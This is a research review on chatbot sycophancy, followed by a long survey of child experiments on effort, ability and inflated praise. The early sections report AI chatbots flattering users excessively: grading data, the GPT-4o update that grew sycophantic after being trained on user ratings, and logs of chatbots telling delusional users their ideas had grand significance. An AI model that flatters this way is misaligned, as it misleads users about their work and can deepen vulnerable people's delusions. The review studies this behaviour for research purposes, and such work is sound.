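Companies can see real conversations, which outside researchers usually can't. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model used as a grader judged 9% of these sycophantic, with higher rates for conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The grading covered whether Claude spoke frankly and held its position under pressure, as well as whether its praise was in proportion to merit, so the rate for excessive praise alone was presumably lower. The sample would mostly exclude requests for feedback on an essay.

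The 9% is well below the 42% SyPr reports for Sonnet 4.6 in moral reasoning. The two sources define flattery differently and study different conversations, since SyPr's fictional users present their own reasoning for judgement. But both show more flattery where there is no clear right answer.

Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic had other models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In another conversation, a user wanted approval for their writing and eventually asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them excessively, while the newer Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5, the successor to the Sonnet model in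 the SyPr tests.

These are a company's assessments of its own products, and they concern sycophancy in general. No SyPr results are known for these newer models, so it is unclear how much excessive praise for essays has fallen, if at all.

### What users notice

People object to some of the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy more than to others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes "excessive flattery") and excitement. In two of the paper's studies, people who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). If users react as these raters did, their complaints may lead developers to remove obvious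 flattery and leave the enthusiasm.

The scale can't show how often chatbots flatter people by default, because the researchers in these studies instructed the chatbots to be either very sycophantic or challenging. The raters also read other people's conversations rather than being flattered themselves.

Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit discussions among people who had noticed chatbots' flattery. They searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and kept posts from July to December 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating rather than harmful, particularly when every answer began by praising the question. One had learned to skip past the compliments. Others tested ChatGPT with business ideas they knew were bad, or gave the same prompt to a competing chatbot. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, so some people get much less praise than they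 would by default.

The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10.0% expressed positive ones. The positive comments often came from people who had found comfort in it during a crisis. The worries about addiction and inflated self-views mentioned earlier were much rarer. But one user said ChatGPT had convinced them that a project would succeed, and that they lost all motivation to continue when they realised the encouragement was flattery. This is a single anecdote, but a study of resilience would need to measure this kind of reaction to disappointment.

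The search terms favoured people who were already thinking about flattery, which would make complaints look too common. But people who believe the praise have no reason to complain about it, so complaints would also miss some of the flattery.

### Chat logs from delusional users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people, 391,562 messages in all. Some had answered a call for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, others came through a support organisation, and journalists had referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

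The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user or would come to. Another model labelled the messages, and it agreed moderately with the researchers (a kappa of 0.57). Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

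These logs are among the few records of heavy flattery over a long period. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, and the logs show that a chatbot can keep up extravagant praise for that long with some users. They don't show how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues selected people because things had gone badly for them and did not compare them with heavy users who were fine. Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages that attributed grand significance. This may be because flattery kept people talking, or because people already absorbed in a grand theory drew more flattery from the chatbot.

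### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented jump in flattery came from a routine update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

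The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI then had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The mechanism is much the same as the rater bias described earlier, with ordinary users instead of paid raters.

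In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called an update to the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A change in training can therefore quickly alter how much praise a very large number of people receive.

The episode offers little evidence of long-term effects, because the update lasted less than a week and OpenAI published no data on users' self-assessment. Such updates also make long-term effects harder to forecast. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a student who used ChatGPT throughout that time would have received feedback from several versions of the model, which may have praised users quite differently.

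## Experiments on praising ability versus praising effort

Experiments on praising ability or effort fit chatbots imperfectly, because chatbots mostly praise the user's work. The experiments are still useful, because the researchers usually praise people and then let them fail, as when the student with the three praised essays eventually gets a C. The first results were dramatic, but later ones were mostly much weaker, and psychologists still argue about why.

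### The original puzzle experiments

The psychologists Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* in 1998. They ran six experiments with 46 to 128 children each, 412 in all. The largest, with fifth graders, went like this:

1. Each child worked on ten moderately difficult puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the piece that completes a pattern.
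2. The experimenter told every child that they had done very well and had solved at least 80% of the puzzles. Some children then heard "You must be smart at these problems", and others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems". A comparison group heard nothing more.
3. The children chose what kind of problem they would like next. Three of the four options were performance goals, such as easy problems or problems that would show how smart they were. The fourth was a learning goal: problems that would teach them a lot, even if they looked less smart.
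4. All the children tried ten much harder puzzles, and the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse.
5. They rated how much they had enjoyed the puzzles, how much they wanted to continue and how well they had done. They also divided the blame for their failure among causes such as low effort and low ability.
6. They worked on a final set of ten moderately difficult puzzles.

Children praised for effort chose the learning goal more often than children praised for intelligence. After the failure, they enjoyed the puzzles more, were keener to continue and were less inclined to blame their ability. They also solved more of the final puzzles. The comparison group's results fell in between. Li and Bates, in *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, put the gap in final scores at about 1.3 standard deviations, equivalent to about 20 IQ points,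 which is a very large effect for one sentence of praise. If scores follow a bell curve, about 90% of the children praised for effort would have scored higher than the average child praised for intelligence.

In another of the six experiments, a second adult who didn't know the children had succeeded earlier gave them the failure task, and the results were the same. So the children were probably not just afraid of losing the first adult's good opinion. The student with the essays is in a similar position, since a chatbot gives the praise and a teacher gives the C.

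Mueller and Dweck could not show whether praising intelligence is worse than giving no praise at all, because even the comparison group heard that they had a really high score.

### Younger children, girls and shame

In *Person versus process praise and criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) had 64 kindergarten children act out small scenes with a teacher. In four scenes the child succeeded, for example by finishing a puzzle, and the teacher gave person praise ("You're really good at this"), process praise ("You must have tried really hard") or outcome praise ("That's the right way to do it"). The children then acted out two scenes in which they made a mistake, and a last one in which they built a faulty Lego house.

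Before the mistakes, all three groups rated themselves almost identically. Afterwards, children who had heard person praise rated the Lego house 1.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.48 for children who had heard process praise. The person-praise group was also less likely to report feeling smart, nice or good, and less likely to suggest a way to fix the house. Kamins and Dweck interpret this as a sign of contingent self-worth, a sense of worth that depends on doing well.

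Outcome praise is the closest match to what chatbots give. Children who heard it rated the house (3.25) and themselves about as highly as the process-praise group did. But they were nearly as likely as the person-praise group to agree that a child who makes mistakes is bad and will stay that way. Both results are tentative because only 12 children heard outcome praise and all the failures were imaginary.

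In *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children's Motivation*, Corpus and Lepper (2007) added the missing comparison group, which heard only "OK" while working. They gave 93 fourth and fifth graders tangrams, puzzles in which seven shapes fit together to make a figure. In the other groups, they praised the child, the product or the process several times. The experimenter then gave the children harder tangrams, told them they had scored 60% and called it "not a very good score". Finally, the children ranked six gifts, including a tangram set.

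Girls who had heard person praise ranked the tangrams at 3.58 on average, where 6 is the top choice. Girls who had heard product or process praise ranked them at 5.17 and 5.08, and girls who had heard only "OK" at 4.63. Boys' rankings did not differ significantly. When the researchers returned, typically three weeks later, the girls' averages were 3.50 for person praise, 5.17 for product praise, 4.83 for process praise and 3.71 for "OK". By then person praise looked hardly worse than no praise, and most of the gap between person praise and the other two kinds reflected the benefits of those two.

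Three weeks is a long follow-up in this field, but each of these averages comes from about 11 girls. Praise also made no significant difference to how long children played with tangrams right after the failure, what they said about their motivation or how they explained their score. In a companion experiment with 76 preschoolers, all three kinds of praise made children more interested in the puzzles days or weeks later.

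Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) studied shame in *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*. They told 313 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 that they would play an online reaction game against a child from another school while the game's webmaster watched. After a practice round, the webmaster sent one of two messages, "Wow, you're great!" or "Wow, you did a great job!", or gave no praise. The computer then announced that the child had won or lost, though the opponent and the webmaster did not exist.

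After losing, children who had read "you're great" felt more ashamed than children who had read "you did a great job" (d = 0.49) or had received no praise (d = 0.55). The effect was strongest in children with low self-esteem. Shame fell among winners regardless of the message. The shame was mild, averaging 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 4 even in the worst-affected group, and the researchers measured it only minutes after the praise. But the setting is unusually similar to using a chatbot, because the praise appeared as text on a screen. The main difference is that the children thought a person had written it.

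Brummelman and colleagues also asked 357 parents to write praise for imaginary children. Parents gave person praise in 30% of their replies to children with low self-esteem, compared with 14% for children with high self-esteem. So adults may give person praise more often to the children it hurts most. A chatbot might do the same if it tries to comfort users who belittle themselves, though the researchers did not test that.

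### Attempts to repeat the puzzle result

Li and Bates ran three studies with 624 children aged 10 to 12 in Harbin, China. The first, with 190 children, followed Mueller and Dweck's procedure closely but without the comparison group. Children praised for effort did better on the final puzzles than those praised for ability, by about 0.24 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.02 to 0.48, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .064). The type of praise made no significant difference to children's choice of goals, their enjoyment or how well they thought they had done.

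Most children in that study had solved every puzzle in the opening set. In the second and third studies, with 222 and 212 children, Li and Bates made the opening puzzles harder and added a more difficult final set. They also wrote a new message that praised effort but denied that ability can change: "Even though we cannot change our basic ability, you work hard at hard problems". If effort praise helps by persuading children that their ability can grow, this message should be harmful.

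In the second study, the message children heard made no difference. In the third, children praised for effort scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on the easier final puzzles than children praised for intelligence (p = .044), and children who heard the new message scored 0.36 higher than those praised for intelligence. There was no difference on the harder final puzzles in either study.

Li and Bates say the success of the new message counts against the idea that effort praise works by changing beliefs about ability. It also suggests that telling children they worked hard can help, whatever they believe about ability. Someone deciding how a chatbot should phrase its praise would care more about this than about the mechanism.

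Averaging the three results for the easier puzzles, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives effort praise an advantage of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.35. Li and Bates call their studies "three failures to replicate", which is fair if the claim is an effect as large as 1.3 standard deviations, but their data do not show that the wording of praise makes no difference.

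*The effects of praise for effort versus praise for intelligence* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 108 Dutch vocational students, with an average age of 17. After the first set, 77% of the students praised for intelligence chose the learning goal, compared with 59% of those praised for effort and 31% of those told only that their score was high. Mueller and Dweck had found that children praised for intelligence chose the learning goal less often than children praised for effort.

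The Dutch students' explanations for failure were also the reverse of the original ones. Those praised for intelligence blamed low effort more, and those praised for effort blamed low ability more. Perhaps people who have just been told they are smart find it hard to blame a lack of intelligence a few minutes later. All the groups solved fewer puzzles in the last set than in the first, with a drop of 1.30 after effort praise, 1.74 after intelligence praise and 2.47 with no extra praise. Only the difference between the effort-praise group and the group with no extra praise was significant.

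In *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues report a preregistered experiment with 150 American children aged 7 and 8. Over video calls, the children solved two easy tangrams. After each one they heard person praise, process praise, one of two comments about how easy the puzzle must have been, or just "You finished the puzzle!" They then had two minutes for a tangram of a camel, too little time to finish it.

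Afterwards, the researchers scored persistence from 0 to 1, using questions such as whether the child would like another try at the camel. The process-praise group averaged 0.64 and the person-praise group 0.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children's feelings about the puzzles and their own skill did not differ significantly either. Children who heard process praise persisted more than those who heard "You finished the puzzle!" (d = 0.61), but this comparison was exploratory and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

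With 30 children in each group, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues could reliably detect only large effects, of about d = 0.8. If the true difference between person and process praise were d = 0.2, an experiment this size would miss it almost nine times in ten. The persistence questions also had low internal consistency, which makes small differences even harder to detect.

### Results that favour effort praise

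Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, used the same kind of puzzles with 103 fifth graders in Beijing. A comparison group heard only how many puzzles they had solved. Between the first and last sets, children praised for ability improved by only 0.11 puzzles, compared with 1.03 for children praised for effort and 1.13 for unpraised children. The children praised for ability also spent about 50 seconds less on the last set than the others did.

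This looks like clear support for the original theory and makes it hard to attribute Li and Bates's weaker results simply to testing Chinese children, although the groups started at different levels. The children praised for ability had solved 7.22 puzzles in the first set, compared with 6.51 for those praised for effort, so they had less room to improve. In the last set the two groups' scores were close, at 7.32 and 7.54. Some of the paper's average ratings also exceed the top of the stated scale, so its figures call for some caution.

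Xing and colleagues also found a possible harm from praising effort. After the first set, children praised for effort reported more test anxiety than unpraised children (3.37 against 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 5), and they later blamed their failure on anxiety more often. The researchers interpret this as self-handicapping, in which people prepare an excuse in case they fail, but it could equally be ordinary anxiety. The researchers suggest that children older than about 11 infer low ability from praise for effort. The children praised for effort improved almost as much as the unpraised ones, so the evidence of harm is limited to how they felt.

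The clearest recent evidence for effort praise comes from physical education. In *Perseverance in motor tasks* (2022), De Meester and colleagues praised 176 Flemish children aged 9 to 13 for success at easy exercises, then gave them exercises too hard for their age. According to Hong's 2026 summary for Teachers College at Columbia University, children given process praise practised longer than those given person praise. They also chose harder exercises than those given neutral praise. Unlike most of the other researchers in this section, De Meester and colleagues timed how long the children kept practising after they had failed.

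However, the wording may have given process praise an advantage. *Perseverance in Physical Education*, a set of slides by the same team (Galle, Haerens and colleagues, 2020), lists the person praise as "Well done, you're very talented". The process praise also thanks the child, with "you tried really hard and I appreciate your effort". If the published experiment used these sentences, some children may have kept going because an adult had said they appreciated the child's effort.

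### Did changed procedures hide the effect?

Defenders of the original result, including Yeager and Dweck in *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies?* (2020), object that replicators changed the procedure and had considerable freedom in analysing their data, either of which could hide a real effect.

Some of the changes could have affected the results. In Li and Bates's first study and in the Dutch one, the opening puzzles were so easy that nearly everyone solved almost all of them. Praise for such easy work may mean little, or may even imply low ability. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues had children fail only once and described the failure neutrally ("You didn't finish the puzzle"). Kamins and Dweck had used two failures because children in a pilot often dismissed a single one as a fluke.

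But the effect was not consistently larger in more faithful replications. Li and Bates's closest replication found an effect of 0.24. To address the problem of very easy opening puzzles, they also tried harder ones, and found effects of 0.06 in one study and 0.26 in the next. If changes to the original procedure had hidden an effect of 1.3, the closest replication should have come much nearer to it.

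The complaint about analysis is partly justified for that first study. Because the opening scores were bunched at the top, Li and Bates adjusted for ability using the second set of puzzles, which the children had attempted after the praise. If the praise had already affected those scores, the adjustment could have removed part of its effect. Without the adjustment, the estimate was still 0.24 but less certain (p = .102). With the adjustment, a one-sided test would have given p = .032. The choice of analysis can therefore decide whether the study counts as a replication, but none of these choices brings the effect close to its original size.

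In their replications, Li and Bates also overstated how much their null results could show. They put their chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at about 85% in each study. The standard formula for a simple comparison of two groups gives about 54% for groups of 95 and about 45% for the groups of 74 in their second study. Adjusting for ability raises these figures somewhat, but not to 85%.

### Growth-mindset lessons

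Praise experiments test a different idea from growth-mindset programmes, though many people accept or reject the two as a single theory. A praise experiment measures the effects of one sentence over half an hour or so. In the programmes, students learn, often in one or two online sessions, that people can develop their intelligence, and researchers then check whether their grades improve. Effort praise could help even if the lessons did nothing, as the new message in Li and Bates's third study suggests, and the reverse is also possible.

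Whether growth-mindset lessons improve achievement is a separate dispute, argued largely through meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *To What Extent and Under Which Circumstances Are Growth Mind-Sets Important to Academic Achievement?* (2018), Sisk and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.08 on achievement, and some sign that the lessons helped poorer students and those at academic risk. Macnamara and Burgoyne, who had both worked on that paper, put the average at d = 0.05 in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* (2023). They attributed much of that effect to weak study designs, selective publication and researchers with a financial interest in the programmes.

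In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Growth Mindset Interventions* (2023), Burnette and colleagues were more positive. They found that effects varied a lot and were larger in groups that researchers had expected to benefit. In a commentary that year, Tipton and colleagues argued that an average over very different students and schools is a poor guide to whom the lessons help. They reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data to account for these differences and found a benefit for struggling students.

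Both sides agree that the average effect on grades is small and disagree mainly about whether certain students gain more. Dweck's replies to disappointing results, which the Dutch paper summarises, mostly concern the lessons too. Dweck argued that teachers misunderstand the idea, that schools copy programmes without adapting them, and that the benefits go mainly to struggling students. The Dutch students had missed out on the general education track, so they seemed to be the kind who should benefit, but the researchers did not check whether they were struggling.

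### Where an effect remains

The table shows how much effort or process praise outperformed ability or person praise after a failure. Li and Bates estimated the value for Mueller and Dweck, and several of the others are calculated from published averages.

| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | Advantage of effort or process praise (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mueller and Dweck | Fifth graders | Final puzzles | about 1.3 |
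| Kamins and Dweck | Ages 5–6 | Choosing to return to a failed task | 0.9 |
| Corpus and Lepper | Fourth and fifth graders | Choice of puzzle as a gift | 1.1 for girls; not significant for boys |
| Brummelman and colleagues | Ages 8–13 | Less shame | 0.49 |
| Li and Bates, three studies | Ages 10–12 | Final puzzles (easier set) | 0.24, 0.06 and 0.26 |
| Dutch vocational students | Average age 17 | Smaller drop in puzzles solved | 0.25 |
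| Xing and colleagues | Average age 11 | Final puzzles | 0.18 |
| Bennett-Pierre and colleagues | Ages 7–8 | Persistence score | 0.22 |

The last six estimates all favour effort or process praise, by 0.06 to 0.26, though only one is significant on its own. A true effect of about 0.2 on performance and persistence would fit them well. An effect that size would be hard to notice in one child, and a researcher would need about 400 children per group to detect it reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because the advantage was only 0.06 on Li and Bates's harder puzzles. In Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' experiment, children felt slightly better about themselves after person praise than after process praise, though this could be chance.

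The effect on shame is larger, and it comes from an experiment with about 50 children in each group, more than most of the early studies had. It fits the theory better than the puzzle scores do, and a child can feel terrible about losing and still do well on the next puzzle. The result still needs to be replicated.

The evidence is weaker for older people, and most of the larger effects come from children under 13. The Dutch teenagers responded almost the same way to both kinds of praise. As Bennett-Pierre and colleagues summarise it, Haimovitz and Corpus found that college students reported more intrinsic motivation after process praise than after person praise, but were no more likely to take extra puzzles home.

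Person praise also seems to harm people only after a failure they take seriously. Kamins and Dweck found no harm before participants made mistakes, and Brummelman and colleagues found none among participants who won. A user who gets only praise may therefore seem unharmed until a teacher or employer criticizes their work or they do badly in an exam. In these experiments the failure came within an hour of the praise, and it is unclear whether praise from months earlier would still affect how someone reacts.

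It is also doubtful that the wording of praise affects calibration. In their first study, Li and Bates found no difference between ability and effort praise in how well people thought they had done, and neither did the Dutch researchers. These comparisons cannot show how praise in general affects self-assessment, because everyone in them was told they had done well.

Few of these researchers compared outcome praise with no praise, which may be the most relevant comparison for chatbots. Weeks after failing, girls in Corpus and Lepper's study still liked the puzzles more if someone had praised their solutions. But they had solved the puzzles they were praised for. If a chatbot calls a student's mediocre essay "insightful," the student has not had the same success and might react quite differently to a C.

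## Experiments on inflated praise and on craving praise

Studies of inflated praise usually include a group of children who get no praise, which many studies of ability and effort praise lack. Researchers have also tested how much the strength of the wording matters, sometimes by adding only the word "incredibly". The effects seem to depend on the child's self-esteem, though the best-known result depends heavily on data from a few children.

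### Who receives inflated praise

In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 712 adults, most of them parents, how they would praise six imaginary children for a drawing, a maths problem or a piano piece. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children described as having low self-esteem, compared with 18% for those described as having high self-esteem (d = 0.46).

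The researchers also filmed 114 parents giving their children twelve maths exercises at home. In about five minutes, parents praised their child six times on average, and a quarter of this praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise (a correlation of −0.23), even after controlling for the number of exercises they got right. This correlation doesn't show whether low self-esteem leads to inflated praise or results from it. The 2017 family study examined that question by following children over time.

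The researchers counted ordinary phrases as inflated, such as "Very good!" and "You made an excellent drawing!" Plain praise included "Good job!" and "You made a nice drawing!" By this standard, a chatbot that calls an essay "excellent" is giving inflated praise.

In their 2016 review, Brummelman and colleagues suggested that well-meaning adults could start a downward spiral in which a child with low self-esteem gets inflated praise, feels worse after a setback, and then gets more of the same praise. Adults may not notice the problem because children usually smile and look confident at first, and any harm comes later.

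### The drawing experiment

The spiral depends on inflated praise discouraging insecure children. To test this, Brummelman and colleagues recruited 240 children aged 8 to 12 at NEMO, a Dutch science museum. The children filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. An experimenter took each drawing away to show an invented "professional painter" in another room and came back with a handwritten note. The note read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!" or "You made a beautiful drawing!", or it contained no comment on the drawing's quality.

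The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, one hard and one easy in each pair. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes on the hard figures but would learn a lot, and that they would learn little from the easy ones.

Children chose about two hard figures on average, and neither praise nor self-esteem made a significant difference overall. However, the effect of praise depended on self-esteem (interaction p = .012). After inflated praise, children with lower self-esteem chose fewer hard figures than children with higher self-esteem. After plain praise they chose more, and with no praise there was no significant difference. The published slopes imply that a child one standard deviation below average in self-esteem would choose about 0.26 fewer hard figures than the average child after inflated praise, and 0.29 more after plain praise.

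Compared with plain praise, inflated praise significantly discouraged children only if their self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average. It encouraged those more than half a standard deviation above average. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, these groups make up about 10% and 31% of children. So even at face value, the result suggests that inflated praise encourages more children than it discourages.

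It is also unclear whether inflated praise is worse than no praise. A rough calculation from the published slopes suggests that the difference between these two groups was not significant (p ≈ .09). Part of the contrast between the inflated and plain notes arose because plain praise seemed to benefit children with low self-esteem.

Brummelman and colleagues' theory assumes that insecure children are afraid of falling short. The researchers didn't measure this fear, but they did test two other explanations. Children rated all the notes as equally sincere, whatever their self-esteem, and neither kind of praise made them think the painter considered them untalented.

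The sincerity ratings suggest that people don't automatically dismiss effusive praise. But these children had little reason to be suspicious, since the painter was supposedly an expert and had no obvious motive to flatter them.

### How a few children affect the result

In *A Practical Illustration of Methods to Deal with Potential Outliers* (2018), Verkoeijen, Polak and Bouwmeester reanalysed the drawing data. An estimate of how self-esteem changes the effect of praise depends heavily on children with very high or very low self-esteem scores, but only six of the 240 children scored below the midpoint of the scale.

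Verkoeijen and colleagues report twelve reanalyses, most of them applying different rules for identifying outliers. The interaction was no longer significant in six, including every one that used a rule that removed any children. This split may make the result look sturdier than it is, because five of the other six removed nobody and so repeated the original analysis. The remaining one was a robust regression, which gives unusual data points less weight, and the original researchers ran it themselves.

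| Children removed | p-value for the interaction | Effect size (η²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original analysis) | .012 | 0.037 |
| The 3 with the lowest self-esteem | .090 | 0.021 |
| The 6 with the lowest self-esteem | .371 | 0.009 |
| 7 with a large influence on the overall results | .135 | 0.018 |
| 17 with a large influence on the interaction | .114 | 0.020 |
| None (robust regression) | .014 | — |

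Some of these removals are questionable. The theory is about children with low self-esteem, so dropping those with the lowest self-esteem removes the best test of the theory. Removing the children who most influenced an interaction can also weaken a real interaction. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the original finding is false, and Verkoeijen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but limited to children with very low self-esteem.

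Still, six children split among three groups are too few to establish what inflated praise does to insecure children in general. Verkoeijen and colleagues add that other researchers have found serious problems with the reliability of this self-esteem questionnaire for Dutch boys aged 8 to 12. Some of the lowest scores may therefore be partly measurement error.

### Praise from parents in virtual reality

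Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, used a different task at the same museum. They asked 202 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a straight line in the air 60 times, wearing a virtual-reality headset and without seeing what they drew. After each attempt, the line turned green for success or red for failure. The computer judged each attempt against the child's own recent ones, so that all the children failed often.

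Halfway through, a parent spoke to the child through headphones and, as instructed, said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about the performance. The researchers then measured exploration, meaning how much children changed their movement after a failed attempt.

The effect of modest praise depended on self-esteem (p = .012). Children well below average in self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after inflated praise or none, while children well above average explored less. The researchers found no effect of inflated praise, whatever the child's self-esteem.

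In both experiments, plain praise ("You did well!") seemed to make children with lower self-esteem more willing to take on difficulty and those with higher self-esteem less willing. The apparent harm of inflated praise ("You did incredibly well!") to insecure children did not recur in the second experiment. The evidence that plain praise helps insecure children is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that inflated praise hurts them. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that insecure children may already have been too anxious about the unfamiliar task for inflated praise to make them much more so, but they did not measure anxiety.

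Even the contrast between modest and inflated praise is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published slopes gives p ≈ .08 for the difference in how self-esteem affected exploration after the two kinds of praise. The researchers also report 72% power to detect the interaction with modest praise, but they calculated this from the effect they had found, so it adds little to the p-value. The task was too short to show whether extra exploration improved the children's drawing.

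The children's trust in the praise may be more relevant to chatbots. By the time their parent spoke, they had failed about 18 of their first 30 attempts. Those who heard "incredibly well" still gave their parent's words an average sincerity rating of 3.08 out of 4, not significantly different from the 2.89 for modest praise. The children apparently didn't dismiss extravagant praise from a parent despite clear evidence of failure, though students may trust a chatbot less.

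Other experiments suggest that the same praise affects children differently. In *When gushing leads to blushing* (Nikolić, Brummelman and colleagues, 2018), children sang in front of an audience, and inflated praise made socially anxious children blush. In a singing experiment described in the University of Amsterdam's *Blushing reveals narcissistic children's concerns about their social image* (2018), narcissistic children blushed at modest praise, perhaps because they had expected more. Blushing does not measure motivation, but both results suggest that no single strength of praise suits everyone.

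### Inflated praise as a sign of low ability

The children in the drawing experiment did not take inflated praise to mean that the painter thought they lacked ability. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, seem to have found the opposite in a preregistered experiment with 63 children aged 10 to 13. The children read about pairs of pupils who had both answered 7 of 10 questions correctly but received different praise from their teacher. For each pair, they had to choose which pupil was smarter and which had tried harder.

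| Praise for the two pupils | Thought the more highly praised pupil was less smart | Thought that pupil had worked harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest and none | 76% | 73% |
| Inflated and none | 76% | 73% |
| Inflated and modest | 79% | 83% |

One child explained that the unpraised pupil already knew everything, while the praised one "still struggled but practiced a lot". This fits the effort-based explanation of Meyer's earlier results.

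The conflict with the drawing experiment probably arose because the children knew different things. Schoneveld and Brummelman's participants could see that both pupils had the same score and compare what the teacher told each of them. They could also assume that the teacher knew the pupils. Children in the drawing experiment were praised by a painter who was a stranger to them and had never seen their work before, and they did not know how the painter had praised anyone else.

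The children's age and the format of the questions may also have contributed. The children in the drawing experiment were 9.85 years old on average, and many may have been too young to make this inference. Schoneveld and Brummelman made children choose one pupil as smarter, even if they thought the two were equal, whereas the children in the drawing experiment rated the painter's opinion on a scale.

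The children seem to have reacted to who got more praise rather than to the word "incredibly". Inflated praise was no more likely than modest praise to make a pupil look less smart than an unpraised classmate. A student alone with a chatbot sees nobody else's feedback, so the drawing experiment is probably the better guide to how they would interpret its praise. This could change if classmates compared replies and found that the chatbot had praised one of two similar essays much more highly.

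In a separate experiment, Schoneveld and Brummelman asked 106 primary school teachers what they would say to imaginary pupils who had earned one of the highest grades in the class. The teachers' praise was inflated 23% of the time for pupils from poor families, compared with 14% for pupils from rich families. The teachers also attributed the poorer pupils' success to effort more often. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but if chatbots learn similar habits from human writing, they might praise users differently depending on what users reveal about their background.

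### Measuring a craving for praise

In the 2014 paper, Brummelman and colleagues wondered whether children who often receive inflated praise could become addicted to it. In *Praise Addiction in Children* (2025), Brummelman, Grapsas and Wiers studied 221 children aged 7 to 13 at the same museum. They define praise addiction as constantly seeking praise, putting it ahead of other activities and feeling distressed without it. They treat it as a trait that people have to different degrees, not a clinical disorder.

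Researchers measured children's craving for praise by adapting the psychiatric criteria for substance addiction into 13 statements for parents to rate, such as "My child needs more and more praise to feel good". In about 70% of their answers, parents said the statement was not at all true of their child. Few children seemed to have serious problems because they wanted praise.

The children then played two rounds of a reaction game much like the one in the shame experiment. In the first round, the fictional webmaster praised them through headphones ten times, twice or not at all, depending on their randomly assigned group. Nobody received praise in the second round. The children rated how much they wanted a compliment before the game and after each round.

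Finally, the children could press a button to hear more praise, such as "Great!" or "Well done!" The first compliment took one press, and each later one took twice as many as the one before, up to 2,048 for the twelfth. Children could stop whenever they liked after the first compliment. Researchers use similar schedules to test how hard animals will work for a drug. The children averaged 95 presses, enough for six compliments, and one pressed 2,203 times.

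Children whose parents rated them higher on praise addiction pressed more. The published model implies about two-thirds more presses for each standard deviation increase on the scale. But the experiment offered no other reward, so some children may have kept pressing out of curiosity or because they liked the challenge.

Children with lower self-esteem scored only slightly higher on praise addiction (a correlation of −0.16), and the link was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Self-esteem was also unrelated to how often children pressed the button (a correlation of −0.01). These results give little support to the idea that insecure children work hardest for praise.

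Praise addiction was uncorrelated with narcissism (0.00). Narcissistic children said they wanted compliments more than other children did, but they did not press the button more. Children with high praise-addiction scores pressed it more but did not report stronger cravings. If adults are similar, asking chatbot users how much they want praise may fail to identify the people who try hardest to get it.

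### Whether praise causes craving

The study doesn't show that praise causes craving. Children who received ten compliments did not report significantly stronger cravings afterwards than the others, and did not press the button significantly more. Cravings rose by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 during the first round, but not significantly more in the praised groups. The competition itself may have made children want reassurance.

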